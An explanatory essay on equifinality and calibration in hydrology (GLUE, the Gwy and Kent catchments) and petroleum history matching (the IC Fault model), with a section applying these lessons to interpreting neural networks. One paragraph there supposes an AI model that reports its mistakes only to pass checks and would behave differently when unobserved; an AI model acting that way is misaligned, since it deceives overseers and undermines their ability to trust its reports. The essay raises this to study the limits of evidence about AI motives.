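# Equifinality and history matching as lessons for inferring the internals of AI models

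## Why many explanations can fit the same record

Equifinality is the condition in which many different explanations of a system reproduce the record of its past behaviour acceptably, so the record alone is not enough to choose among them. The term is used mostly in hydrology, but petroleum engineers face the same problem with oil reservoirs and climate scientists face it with the atmosphere. All three fields have developed methods for reasoning under it. Artificial intelligence researchers now face a similar problem when they observe a neural network's behaviour, propose an account of the computation or goal behind it, and find that the account fits. That fit is weaker evidence for the account if many other accounts would also have fitted.

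The older fields work with simulators, computer programs that calculate how a physical system behaves. A hydrologist's simulator computes a river's flow at one point from the rainfall over the catchment, the land that drains to that point. Its equations contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold and how fast it drains. A parameter set is one choice of values for all the parameters.

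Hydrologists cannot measure these values in the field. A river simulator divides the ground into blocks between about 10 metres and a kilometre across, and, as Beven explained in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* (2001), no instrument measures soil directly at that scale. Averaging small samples does not help much, because the extremes within a block can matter more than the mean. Hydrologists therefore calibrate the simulator, which means they run it with different parameter sets, compare the calculated flow with past measurements, and keep the sets that bring the two close.

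Calibration can succeed and still leave the parameters unknown. Identifiability means that the available data and assumptions single out one answer. *Introductory overview of identifiability analysis* (Guillaume, Jakeman and colleagues, 2019) defines this strictly. If f(θ, u) is the output of a simulator with parameter set θ and inputs u, the simulator is globally identifiable at a parameter set θ* when f(θ, u) = f(θ*, u) only for θ = θ*, so any other values would change the output somewhere. Local identifiability is weaker and requires only that no other parameter set near θ* give the same output. For example, if y = x² and y is 9, then x may be 3 or −3. Each is the only solution in its own neighbourhood, so x is locally but not globally identifiable. Identifiability in this sense either holds or doesn't, whereas equifinality requires only that different parameter sets fit acceptably, and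 somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

### A worked example

Take a simulator with two inputs and two parameters, whose output is a·x1 + b·x2. The inputs could be rainfall on the upper and lower halves of a catchment, with a and b standing for how strongly each half feeds the river. Suppose that in the whole record x1 and x2 always equal 1, and the output is always 6. Here are three parameter sets that fit perfectly, with what each predicts for a day when all the rain falls on the upper half:

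| a | b | Output when x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | Output when x1 = 2, x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Adding d to a and subtracting d from b changes the output by d·(x1 − x2), which is zero for any d when the two inputs are equal. The record therefore can't distinguish the pairs, and more days of the same rain wouldn't help. Neither would heavier rain that kept the inputs equal, because every pair gives 60 at x1 = x2 = 10. Only an observation in which x1 and x2 differ can separate the pairs.

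Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what we want to predict. For storms that wet both halves equally, we need only the sum a + b, which the record fixes at 6. For the storm in the last column, the record allows any answer from 0 to 12, even if we require both parameters to be non-negative.

We also can't judge a value of a on its own, since 5 is good when b is 1 and bad when b is 5. Beven draws the same lesson from real catchments, where whether a parameter value gives good results usually depends on the other values in the set. Hydrologists who combine parameter values published for other places therefore can't be sure the set will work, even if each value was the best one where it came from.

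### Three causes, with different remedies

In the example, the equation is sound, and equifinality arises because the record varies too little. Equifinality can also come from the equation itself or from errors. Identifying the source matters because a remedy for one does not fix another.

The most stubborn cause is having too many parameters. Guillaume and colleagues illustrate it with a waiter who regularly serves the same two customers. They pay a single bill and pool their cash tips, and the waiter wants to know what percentage each of them gives. The tip is r = (θ1 + θ2)·X, where X is the bill and θ1 and θ2 are the two percentages. The waiter can collect years of records, for large and small bills, and still learn only the sum of the percentages. A different kind of observation would help, such as seeing who puts down which notes. Hydrologists run into the same problem because testing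 an idea about how a catchment works requires adding the process to the simulator. Each new process brings parameters, often without new measurements to constrain them. Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, concludes that more physical realism can make the problem worse, so equifinality will not necessarily fade as simulators improve.

Too little variety in the data is easier to fix, at least in principle. A simulator may contain a good equation for melting snow, but if no snow fell during the years of the record, the melt parameters could have almost any value without affecting the fit. Extending the record might help if the added years include even one snowy winter, but not otherwise. Guillaume and colleagues single out climate change as the case where this problem is most serious, because the simulator has to predict conditions that are absent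 from the historical record.

Finally, errors can make an otherwise decisive comparison inconclusive. In the two-parameter example, on a day with x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.9, the three pairs would predict 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4. An exact measurement could distinguish them, but if the river gauge may be off by half a unit, a reading of 6 is compatible with all three.

Errors in the simulator's structure also make inference harder because other errors can cancel them out. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) gives an example from rainfall-runoff modelling. Simulators commonly predict too little flow at the end of a long dry spell. A hydrologist who treats the rainfall figures as adjustable can correct this by raising them for the first storms. That may leave too much water in the simulated soil, which the hydrologist can then offset by lowering the figures for later storms. The fit improves,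 but the adjusted rainfall may have little to do with the rain that fell. Errors in the input data, the equations and the gauge all contribute to the single gap between prediction and measurement at a given time and place, in unknown proportions.

### The history of the word

The term "equifinality" was first used to describe living things. *General System Theory*, by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968), contrasts closed systems with open ones, which exchange matter with their surroundings. In a closed system, the initial conditions determine the final state, so changing the planets' current positions would change their later ones. An open system can show equifinality, reaching the same final state "from different initial conditions and in different ways". Von Bertalanffy's example is a normal sea urchin, which can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs.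 The embryologist Hans Driesch had taken this as proof that a soul-like factor guides life towards its goal. Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system that reaches a steady state must behave this way, even without such a factor.

Geomorphologists took up the idea, and Chorley's *Geomorphology and general systems theory* (1962) joined the two subjects in its title. Course notes for the University of Regina's *Geography 423* use meanders as an example. Meltwater on glaciers and currents in the ocean and the atmosphere all wind in much the same way, despite different beginnings. In geomorphology, the word also came to express doubt about inferring causes. Von Bertalanffy used equifinality to describe where a system ends up, but geomorphologists have to work back from a landform to its cause. If several histories lead to the same shape, they cannot tell from the shape alone which one occurred.

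Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, brought the word equifinality into the study of simulators. Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, trace its first use in hydrology to Beven's 1975 doctoral thesis, and its use as a principle for judging simulators to a 1993 paper. In the thesis, Beven's simulator of the East Twin, a 21-hectare catchment in the UK, failed to reproduce the flow of the stream or the level of the water table. Beven says his later ideas grew out of that experience.

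The manifesto of 2005 is the fullest statement of what Beven calls the equifinality thesis, which holds that a catchment has many acceptable representations, that the data cannot easily rule them out, and that predictions should take all of them into account. These representations can differ in their equations as well as their parameter values. Freer and Beven (2001) had written in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* that equifinality "may be endemic" to simulating complex environmental systems, but in the manifesto Beven drops the "may" and says that it is endemic.

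Beven uses the word "equifinality" instead of older terms, such as the statisticians' "non-identifiability", because he thinks those terms assume there is one true description to be found. Calling a parameter set non-identifiable supposes that one best set exists and that better measurements would find it. Hydrologists generally spoke of non-uniqueness, meaning that there were several apparent optima and, regrettably, the data did not show which was the real one. Equifinality, as Beven uses it, drops the assumption that anyone will find a single correct description with the measurements they are likely to have. The supposed optimum can even move when the calibration period or the measure of fit changes.

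In the early 1990s, groups at the University of Arizona and at Lancaster each ran simulators with many randomly chosen parameter sets and found good fits scattered widely. The Arizona group then worked on better methods of searching for the optimum, while the Lancaster group stopped looking for it and developed GLUE, a method that keeps every acceptable parameter set and predicts with all of them.

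Many hydrologists disliked the Lancaster answer, which accepts many descriptions that fit the same record. Beven concedes that they had a reason, since science is supposed to work towards one correct description and people who pay for predictions may see many descriptions as a failure. He defends the surviving candidates as working hypotheses. They all fit the record but differ in some of their other predictions, so a hydrologist can find where those predictions differ and take measurements there. Equifinality is therefore always relative to the available data, and new data may end it.

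A new kind of measurement can rule out models that fit the existing record, as in an example that Khatami and colleagues report from the hydrologists Ebel and Loague. Ebel and Loague simulated an experimental catchment under five different assumptions about its initial and boundary conditions, including how wet and how permeable the soil was. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. All five simulations matched river flow tolerably well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82. But when Ebel and Loague compared the simulated water pressure in the ground with measurements at three locations, four of the five scored below zero. The fifth had scored 0.76 on river flow, so the simulation that best matched the river was wrong about conditions underground.

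Khatami and colleagues also cite a case in which the rival explanations are different physical processes. Rain can run off the land because it falls faster than the soil can absorb it or because the soil is already saturated. Grayson and colleagues showed in 1992 that a simulator could reproduce the same river record with either process, but with very different patterns of flow across the land. An excellent fit to the river record alone therefore can't show which process caused the runoff.

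### What researchers infer about an AI model

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers, like a simulator's parameters, but anyone who has the network's files can read every weight exactly and run the network again on any input. Researchers have to infer a description of what the weights do together that is short enough for a person to follow. That description can suffer from equifinality, so in this respect it, rather than the weights, corresponds to the hydrologist's parameter set, though the comparison has limits.

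One kind of description is a mechanism claim, which states which internal computation produces a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. In its example, a researcher studying a network that recognises rectangles might claim that some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks for four right angles. The parts of a network said to carry out a behaviour are together called a circuit.

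Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network, which means changing values inside it and seeing how the output changes. They might set the supposed right-angle detectors to zero and expect the network to stop recognising rectangles. Or they might record the values in the last part while the network processes a rectangle, copy them in while it processes a circle, and expect it to report a rectangle. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes the same pattern in work on language models, where researchers trace a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, to a set of components and then intervene on those components to confirm the finding. Hydrologists have no test this powerful because they cannot reset the water table and replay the storm. Still, more than one description may fit the results of interventions, as with any other observations.

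Méloux and colleagues apply the statistical idea of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Two explanations may both be right if they describe a network at different levels, for example one in terms of edges and angles and the other in terms of individual neurons. The researchers treat two explanations as conflicting when they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

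A motive claim states the goal that a behaviour serves. It is riskier than a summary of what the system has done because it implies what the system would do in other situations. Suppose an AI model reports its own mistakes every time, and a person checks every report. The model's goal could be to keep the user informed or to pass the check. These two goals correspond to the earlier x1 and x2, which are equal throughout the record, and a and b are the weights the system gives to each. Ten thousand more checked reports would fit both motives equally well. The motives imply different behaviour when the system has made a mistake and nobody is going to check. Someone deciding whether to trust the system most needs to know what it would do in that case.

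## The GLUE method on the Gwy catchment in Wales

The Gwy is a small upland catchment at Plynlimon in mid-Wales, near the source of the River Wye. In 1992 Keith Beven and Andrew Binley used it to demonstrate a way of making predictions without first picking a best parameter set. About twenty years later they studied it again with a thousand times as many runs and a stricter test, which every parameter set failed.

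Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, used Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE). In this method, every acceptable parameter set contributes to the prediction in proportion to how well it has fitted the data so far.

### How GLUE works

A hydrologist using GLUE first chooses which parameters to vary and gives each one a range of values that seem physically possible for the catchment. A computer then draws a parameter set by picking a value for each parameter at random from its range. If the hydrologist has no reason to favour any part of a range, every value in it is equally likely. The computer draws hundreds or thousands of sets this way and runs the simulator once with each.

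Next, the hydrologist scores each run by how closely the calculated flows follow the measured ones. Beven and Binley call this score a likelihood measure. The name can mislead, because in statistics the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. A GLUE score doesn't have to be a probability of anything. It only has to rise as the fit improves and drop to zero for runs that the hydrologist considers unacceptable. A common choice is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

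E = 1 − Σ(oₜ − sₜ)² / Σ(oₜ − ō)²

Here oₜ is the measured flow at time t, sₜ is the calculated flow and ō is the average measured flow. A perfect run scores 1, and a run that always predicts the average scores 0.

The hydrologist then sets a threshold and rejects every run that scores below it. Dividing each remaining score by the total of the remaining scores gives the weights. If Lᵢ is the score of run i, its weight is

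wᵢ = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ

and the weights add up to 1. To predict a new storm, the hydrologist runs the simulator with every surviving parameter set, sorts the predicted flows at each moment from lowest to highest, and adds up the weights along the way. The flow at which the running total reaches 5% is the lower prediction limit, and the flow at which it reaches 95% is the upper one.

When measurements from another storm arrive, the hydrologist scores the surviving sets again and multiplies each old weight by the new score:

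wᵢ(new) = wᵢ(old) · Lᵢ(new) / Σⱼ wⱼ(old) · Lⱼ(new)

This has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs given evidence. The old weight corresponds to the prior belief and the new score to the evidence. GLUE also allows other ways of combining scores.

The following invented example has four runs and a rejection threshold of 0.3:

| Run | Score on storm 1 | Weight | Score on storm 2 | Updated weight | Predicted peak of storm 3 |
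|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 26 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 38 |
| D | 0.2 | rejected | | | |

Run A fitted the first storm best but the second poorly, so it lost weight to B and C. The total weight on runs that predicted a peak of 26 or more rose from 0.60 to 0.75, without anyone having to decide which of the three runs was correct.

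### What the score does to the weights

Beven and Binley studied four storms on the Gwy using IHDM4, the fourth version of the Institute of Hydrology Distributed Model. It represents a catchment as hillslopes that drain into stream channels and calculates how water moves through the soil and over the ground. They varied four parameters, each within a fixed range: how fast saturated soil transmits water, how much water the soil holds when full, how wet it is when the storm begins, and how much the roughness of the ground slows water running over it.

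They could run the model only 500 times in 1992. That is sparse coverage for four parameters, since a regular grid of 500 points would include fewer than five values of each. A grid of 500,000 points, the number of runs in the later study, would include about 27 values of each.

The score in 1992 came from the variance of a run's errors, written σ², which is roughly the average squared gap between calculated and measured flow. Each run's likelihood measure was

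L = (σ²)^(−N)

where the hydrologist chooses N. With N = 0, every surviving run gets the same weight. As N grows, weight moves towards the runs with the smallest errors, until the best run has nearly all of it. The choice of N therefore affects how wide the prediction limits are, and the river record does not determine N.

A formal likelihood removes this freedom. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the likelihood of a run is the product of one probability term for each measured flow. When σ² is set to the run's own error variance, this product is proportional to (σ²)^(−T/2), where T is the number of measurements. This is the 1992 formula with N fixed at T/2.

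The choice of likelihood greatly changes the weights. If one run on a record of 200 flows has an error variance 10% larger than another's, it gets 91% of the better run's weight with N = 1, but only about one fourteen-thousandth of it with the formal likelihood. When Beven and Binley applied a formal likelihood to the Gwy, nearly all the weight went to a few of the 500,000 runs. Equifinality had apparently vanished, although those runs matched the flows little better than many others did.

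Such confidence is unjustified because the measurements are not separate pieces of evidence. A simulator that underestimates the flow at noon will usually underestimate it at one o'clock too, so 200 such errors carry less information than 200 independent ones. Statisticians can include this dependence in a formal likelihood, which makes the weights less extreme. A large part of the later dispute is about whether they can describe the dependence well enough.

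A formal likelihood also only compares candidates with each other. The weights add up to 1 however badly all the candidates fit, and a larger estimate of the error variance can accommodate a poor simulator. Beven, Smith and Wood (2011), in *On the colour and spin of epistemic error*, object that "there is no mechanism for total model rejection" in this approach. Comparing two proposed mechanisms for a neural network's behaviour and adopting the one that fits better has the same flaw, because the comparison can't reveal that both are wrong.

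Every candidate can fail GLUE's threshold, but someone has to choose that threshold. The scores usually range from good to bad without a natural break, and Beven and colleagues concede that any cut-off is subjective.

### Half a million failures

In his 2005 manifesto, Beven had proposed a more demanding test, which he called limits of acceptability. For each measurement, the hydrologist decides how far a run's calculated value may differ from it, allowing for known errors in the data. The run has to stay within those limits, instead of being judged by one overall score.

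Beven and Binley (2014) applied the test to the Gwy in their re-analysis, *GLUE*, using limits of 10% and 20% on either side of each observed flow. All 500,000 runs failed under both. In storm 1, the best run stayed within the 20% limits for 82% of the flows. Beven and Binley concluded that there were good reasons to reject IHDM4 for these data.

An average score can easily conceal such failures. Here is an invented storm with six flow measurements:

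| Measured flow | Calculated flow | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +50% |
| 4 | 3 | −25% |
| 20 | 19 | −5% |
| 12 | 13 | +8% |
| 6 | 7.5 | +25% |
| 4 | 5 | +25% |

The squared errors add up to 7.25, and the squared differences between the measured flows and their average of 8 add up to 232. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 − 7.25/232, or 0.97, which most hydrologists would regard as excellent. Yet the run falls outside the 20% limits at four of the six points. The flood peak accounts for most of the 232, so a run that gets the peak nearly right can be badly wrong at low flows and still score well. Judging an account of a neural network by its average agreement with the network's outputs carries the same risk, especially if few cases would expose a wrong account.

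The limits carry the opposite risk, because one bad measurement could reject a good simulator. At the Gwy, there were too many misses for a single bad reading to be a likely explanation. Sparse sampling is also a less likely explanation with 500,000 runs than with 500, although no random sample can rule out an acceptable parameter set between the sampled points. The other possible explanations are errors in the simulator's equations, the rainfall figures or the flow measurements, or limits that were too narrow. Some runs might well have passed if the limits had allowed errors of 40%.

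Beven and Binley call the result positive, at least for research, because it creates demand for better simulators or better data. Under the 1992 weighting scheme, the same runs had given usable prediction limits, and hydrologists had no particular reason to question the simulator. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) makes the point more generally: "Model rejection is a good thing", because it forces hydrologists to improve.

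Rejecting a simulator creates a problem for someone who has to decide this year whether to build a flood wall. Beven and Binley acknowledge this and raise the ethical problem that decision-makers may be relying on a simulator despite evidence for rejecting it. If they have nothing better, they at least need to know that the simulator failed and where.

### The statistical case against GLUE

Statisticians and many hydrologists had objected to GLUE well before the re-analysis, mainly because of its informal scores. In 2006 the statistician Pietro Mantovan and the hydrologist Ezio Todini called the method incoherent. In ordinary Bayesian inference, further measurements should add information, and an analyst should get the same result from using a record all at once or one storm at a time. GLUE with an informal score can violate both principles.

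For example, suppose the second year of a record has exactly the same flows and errors as the first. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for the two years together equals the efficiency for one, so the extra year doesn't change the weights. But if the hydrologist scores the years separately and multiplies the scores, good runs gain weight over poor ones, so the conclusions depend on how the hydrologist divides the record. Todini repeated the criticism with Martina and Mantovan (2007), writing that GLUE does not extract information efficiently from the observations.

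Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008) tested GLUE on a problem with a known answer in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*. They used a simulator in which runoff depends linearly on rainfall, so that calibration becomes linear regression, which has exact formulas for the uncertainty. GLUE with an informal score generally failed to reproduce the precision of the parameters or the gap between predictions and future observations. They concluded that an arbitrary score gives "arbitrary results without statistical validity". The procedure of random sampling and weighting was sound, because it agreed with the exact formulas when they replaced the informal score with a valid likelihood.

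Stedinger and colleagues also pointed out that most GLUE studies calculate limits only for the average prediction. A future measurement will differ from that prediction by an additional error, which comes from the gauge and from everything the simulator leaves out. So there is no reason to expect 90% of future measurements to fall inside these 90% limits.

The objections to GLUE became more searching after Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011) recommended testing several explicit hypotheses about each part of a catchment. Beven and others defended GLUE, and Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) asked in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al* what a GLUE user is supposed to check after choosing a score. A Bayesian hydrologist states assumptions about the errors, calculates the results, compares the assumptions with the actual errors, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. The Nash–Sutcliffe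 efficiency also involves assumptions about errors, but nobody has stated them, so nobody can test or relax them one at a time.

Clark and colleagues extended this argument to limits of acceptability. A rule that accepts any error up to a fixed size and none beyond it resembles a rectangular probability distribution. Other GLUE studies had used triangles and trapezoids, which give more credit to calculated flows near the middle of the limits. Clark and colleagues considered these to be error models of the sort that Bayesians use, and thought GLUE was moving towards the methods its proponents had rejected. The newer scores also treated each time step independently, although errors in river flow usually persist from one step to the next. Clark and colleagues found no study that had checked the chosen shapes against the data afterwards.

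### Beven's reply

Beven's defence depends on distinguishing aleatory from epistemic errors. Aleatory errors are random, like the throws of a die, and a probability distribution describes them well. Epistemic errors come from lack of knowledge, as when a storm passes between the rain gauges or a hydrologist leaves out a process that turns out to matter. Estimates of flood flows are especially prone to epistemic error because hydrologists often make them by extending a curve beyond the highest water level at which anyone has measured the flow.

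When the rain gauges largely miss a storm, the river rises but the simulated river barely moves. The simulated soil then remains too dry, so the calculated flow stays too low for some time and the error shrinks gradually. After the next storm, the error may have a different size, direction and duration. Beven and colleagues argue that no fixed statistical description of the errors will hold through such a sequence, and still less in the future period the hydrologist wants to predict. Some data may even be "disinformative", meaning that fitting them makes the parameter values worse. A formal likelihood nevertheless treats each error as evidence of a known strength, which leads to the excessive concentration of weight that appeared at the Gwy.

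*So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* (Beven, Smith and Freer, 2008) answered Mantovan and Todini by describing formal Bayesian inference as a special case of GLUE, available to anyone willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. The critics' demonstrations satisfied such assumptions by design. Both Mantovan and Todini's study and the one by Stedinger and colleagues used hypothetical cases in which the simulator's structure was known to be correct, which hydrologists never know when they model a real catchment.

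Clark and colleagues do not accept this as an excuse, because a method that performs poorly when the simulator is right gives little reason for confidence when the simulator is wrong. They note that GLUE underestimated the total uncertainty in every experiment that Montanari published in 2005. They also reject the idea that probability can't describe an error just because we don't know its cause. A hydrologist can propose a description of the errors, including one that changes over time, and test it on data not used in the calibration.

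The critics have the better argument about the informal scores. If a hydrologist labels two flows as 5% and 95% limits, users will read them as probabilities, and the regression test showed that they can't be read that way. The test is less relevant to rejecting simulators, because it included no wrong simulator and so could not show whether a method would detect one. The Gwy study showed that a simulator can fail the limits, but nobody knows the true parameters and processes of the Gwy, so the study could not show how often such limits would reject a simulator that should be kept.

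Beven and colleagues report that the two approaches give rather similar estimates of uncertainty when the simulator's runs can cover the observations, so in practice they may disagree less than the argument suggests. They differ more when no choice of parameters can reproduce some part of the record, which is also when being able to reject every choice matters most.

### Limits drawn from the data

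A critic can fairly ask why a hydrologist should use the round limits of 10% and 20%. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* recommends setting limits before running the model, using estimates of the errors in the rainfall and flow data. Beven, Page and colleagues (2024), in *UPH Problem 20*, tried this on the River Kent, which drains 210 square kilometres of Cumbria in northern England. They wanted parameter sets that could later predict the effects of natural flood management measures.

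They began with the runoff coefficient, the volume of river water that a storm produces divided by the volume of rain. Some storms on the Kent had coefficients above 1, which would mean that more water flowed out than fell. The likely cause is measurement error, particularly since the catchment has no rain gauges on its higher ground. For each storm, the researchers found past storms with similar rainfall, peak flow and initial wetness. They then used the central 95% of those storms' runoff coefficients to set limits on how far a calculated flow could differ from the recorded one.

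They then ran a simulator called Dynamic Topmodel with 100,000 random parameter sets. When they applied the limits at every time step, all 100,000 failed, even though some had efficiencies above 0.9.

The researchers next allowed the timing to be wrong by up to two hours, because their limits covered errors in volume but not in timing. With this allowance, 3,349 parameter sets gave acceptable values for the 26 highest peaks. In a further test, they ranked the time steps by flow and allowed up to 5% of them to fall outside the limits. For flows above 10 cubic metres per second, 2,064 sets passed. None of the runs with the highest efficiencies was among them, since some of those runs predicted the peaks less well. Choosing the best average fit would therefore have meant choosing parameter sets that failed at the task the researchers needed them for.

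Storm Desmond in 2015 shows how a close fit can mislead. It produced the largest flood on the Kent's record, 527 cubic metres per second, with a runoff coefficient above 1.05, meaning that the recorded runoff exceeded the recorded rainfall. A simulator that conserves water should therefore fall short of the recorded flow. A run that matched the flood exactly would probably have compensated for the faulty data.

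The timing allowance has a sensible physical justification, but the researchers introduced it after the strict test had rejected every set. Anyone free to relax the limits after seeing the results can usually find some sets that pass. Beven and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by concluding only that the surviving sets might be fit for predicting peaks, even if not for the full range of flows.

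Even well-chosen limits on river flow do not solve the problem of errors that cancel out. Clark and colleagues say this problem affects GLUE as much as any other method that tests only the total output. They favour rejection when it is "properly justified", but object to discarding a whole simulator because its final output fails. The Gwy result doesn't identify which part of IHDM4 was at fault, if any was, and some of its components may be good. Clark and colleagues suggest changing one component at a time and comparing the results with several kinds of measurement, such as soil moisture as well as river flow.

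Beven's side has also made concessions. Beven and Lane wrote in 2019 that invalidating a simulator becomes less objective once hydrologists admit to epistemic errors in the data. As alternative techniques for rejecting simulators, they discussed Bayesian likelihoods, GLUE's limits of acceptability, and implausibility, a measure that climate scientists use to rule out parameter settings. *A short history of philosophies of hydrological model evaluation and hypothesis testing*, a 2025 review, still treats Bayesian methods and limits of acceptability as separate approaches. Both camps now want hydrologists to state their assumptions and be willing to reject a simulator, but they still disagree about whether a probability distribution can adequately represent errors whose causes nobody understands.

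## The IC Fault model, an invented oil field with a known answer

Hydrologists arguing over GLUE could never fully separate errors in the rainfall data from errors in the simulator, because nobody knows the true state of a real catchment. Petroleum engineers at Imperial College London avoided this problem by inventing an oil field. They used a simulator to produce the field's "observations", then used the same simulator to infer the field's properties from them. The simulator's equations were exactly right and the engineers knew the true parameters, but calibration still led to the wrong parameters.

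Petroleum engineers call this kind of calibration "history matching". They need to predict how much oil a reservoir will yield, but the oil lies in porous rock that they can sample only where they have drilled. Their simulators divide the rock into blocks and calculate how oil and water move between them. The results depend heavily on permeability, which measures how easily fluids pass through the rock. Engineers adjust such properties until the calculated production resembles the field's past production, then use the simulator to predict future production.

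Engineers can adjust the parameters by hand or with a search algorithm. According to *History matching and forecasting*, in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, work on automatic methods first appeared in the 1960s, and it is becoming common to produce several matched parameter sets. The Society of Petroleum Engineers accepts that a good match does not ensure a reliable forecast, but considers it rash to forecast without a reasonable match.

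Even so, Wahab (2010), in *Construction of the Midge History Match Model*, found that most studies assumed a single solution at the correct parameters. On that assumption, a model that matches the field's history well also describes the reservoir well, and so forecasts well. Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006), in *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, observed that when a calibrated simulator predicts badly, people usually conclude that the simulator needs improving.

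### The field and its record

The IC Fault model is a vertical slice through an invented oil reservoir, 1,000 feet wide and 60 feet thick. It has six layers of sand, alternating between good sand, which fluids pass through easily, and poor sand, which they don't (Mohamed, 2011, *Novel Sampling Techniques for Reservoir History Matching Optimisation and Uncertainty Quantification*). A well at the left edge injects water, which pushes oil towards a producing well at the right edge. A vertical fault halfway between the wells cuts through all the layers, and the rock on one side has slipped relative to the other. The vertical distance it has slipped is called the throw.

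Only three numbers are unknown:

| Parameter | Range searched | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Permeability of the good sand | 100 to 200 millidarcies | 131.6 |
| Permeability of the poor sand | 0 to 50 millidarcies | 1.3 |
| Throw of the fault | 0 to 60 feet | 10.4 |

The history consists of three years of monthly oil and water production rates, and the forecast covers the next seven years. Mohamed measured the fit with a misfit M, which is zero for a perfect match:

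M = (1/2T) · Σ (observed rate − calculated rate)² / σ²

The sum covers both fluids and all T = 36 months, except that water is included only from the month it first appears. The allowance for error, σ, is 3% of the observed rate. M would be about 1 if every calculated rate were wrong by 3%, and about 25 if every rate were wrong by 15%.

### Good fits in separate places

According to Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, Jonathan Carter, one of the Imperial College engineers, originally wanted to know what happens when a simulator's physics is slightly wrong, and he needed a perfect simulator for comparison. Calibrating the perfect simulator to its own output was supposed to be a routine step that would return the original parameters. Instead, many different parameter sets seemed to fit the three years, and the calibrated simulator made "terrible predictions" of what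 followed.

Tavassoli, Carter and King (2005), in *An analysis of history matching errors*, varied each of the three parameters in turn while holding the other two fixed. Mohamed did the same with the fixed pair at their true values, and found three steep dips in the misfit across the range of the throw. An engineer who knew both permeabilities exactly could therefore still choose the wrong throw.

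Many search algorithms are prone to this mistake. A hill-climbing algorithm, for instance, makes a small change to the parameters, keeps it if the fit improves, and stops when no small change helps. If it starts near the wrong dip, it will stop at the bottom, because every route to the true dip first makes the fit worse.

The simulator is quick to run, so engineers could also sample the whole parameter range at random. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) describes a stored collection of 159,661 runs and says the field has become a benchmark for history matching because calibrating it is so complex. Mohamed regenerated a collection of the same size and plotted every run with a misfit of 25 or less. The points formed a twisting ribbon through the three-dimensional parameter space. Mohamed used this generous cut-off, which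 admits errors of around 15%, only to show the shape. Moving along the ribbon means changing several parameters together, so here too an engineer can't judge them one at a time.

Even 159,661 runs, spread evenly, would give only about 54 values of each parameter. Neighbouring values of the poor sand's permeability would be 0.9 millidarcies apart, and the true value is only 1.3 millidarcies. A run one step from the truth would therefore have that permeability wrong by about 70%. If the dip around the truth is narrow, such a run may fit worse than one near the bottom of a different dip. The best run in a large random collection may therefore be in the wrong dip, even though the true parameters fit their own record perfectly.

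So even if the three parameters are strictly identifiable, an engineer with a finite number of runs and a 3% error allowance can't use that.

### What happens when the fault moves

The throw determines which layers touch across the fault. With no throw, each good layer on the left continues straight into the same layer on the right, and water crosses easily. As one side drops, good sand meets poor sand and the path narrows. If it drops further, good layers line up again, but each with a different good layer than before.

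A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose the layers thin by one foot at a time, from 12.5 feet at the top to 7.5 at the bottom, which agrees with the total of 60, and suppose the top layer is good sand. The length of fault along which good sand touches good sand is then:

| Throw (feet) | Good sand touching good sand (feet) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 |
| 10.4 (true value) | 3.1 |
| 22 | 17.0 |
| 33 | 3.0 |
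| 42 | 8.5 |
| 49.5 | 3.0 |

Three widely separated throws leave an opening of about 3 feet. The good sand is about a hundred times as permeable as the poor sand, so the size of this opening strongly affects how fast water can cross. Putting poor sand on top shifts the later throws by a few feet but keeps the pattern. The simulator models much more than this, including flow through the poor sand, so the table can't give the exact positions of the dips in the misfit. But it does show why a throw of 20 feet can fit worse than one of 33 feet, even though 20 feet is closer to the truth.

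The same geometry may explain why the forecasts differ. At 10.4 feet, the opening connects to two good layers on the side that dropped. At 33 feet, all of it connects to the top good layer on that side, and the two good layers below are almost cut off. Similar amounts of fluid might cross the fault for a few years in both cases, but the water would sweep through different parts of the reservoir and leave different amounts of oil to recover.

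### The seven-year forecast

A single best fit may be a poor guide, but keeping many fits and weighting them, as GLUE does, did not fully solve the problem here. Mohamed used the collection of runs in a Bayesian calculation to give a range for the field's total oil production. The true field produced less than the lower limit of that range, which production had an estimated 90% chance of exceeding.

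One miss is weak evidence against the method, since a correct 90% limit should fail one time in ten. The true field's poor sand also had a permeability in the lowest 3% of the search range, so about 97% of the random runs began with poor sand that was more permeable than the true field's. Three years of data may not have been enough to outweigh that starting assumption.

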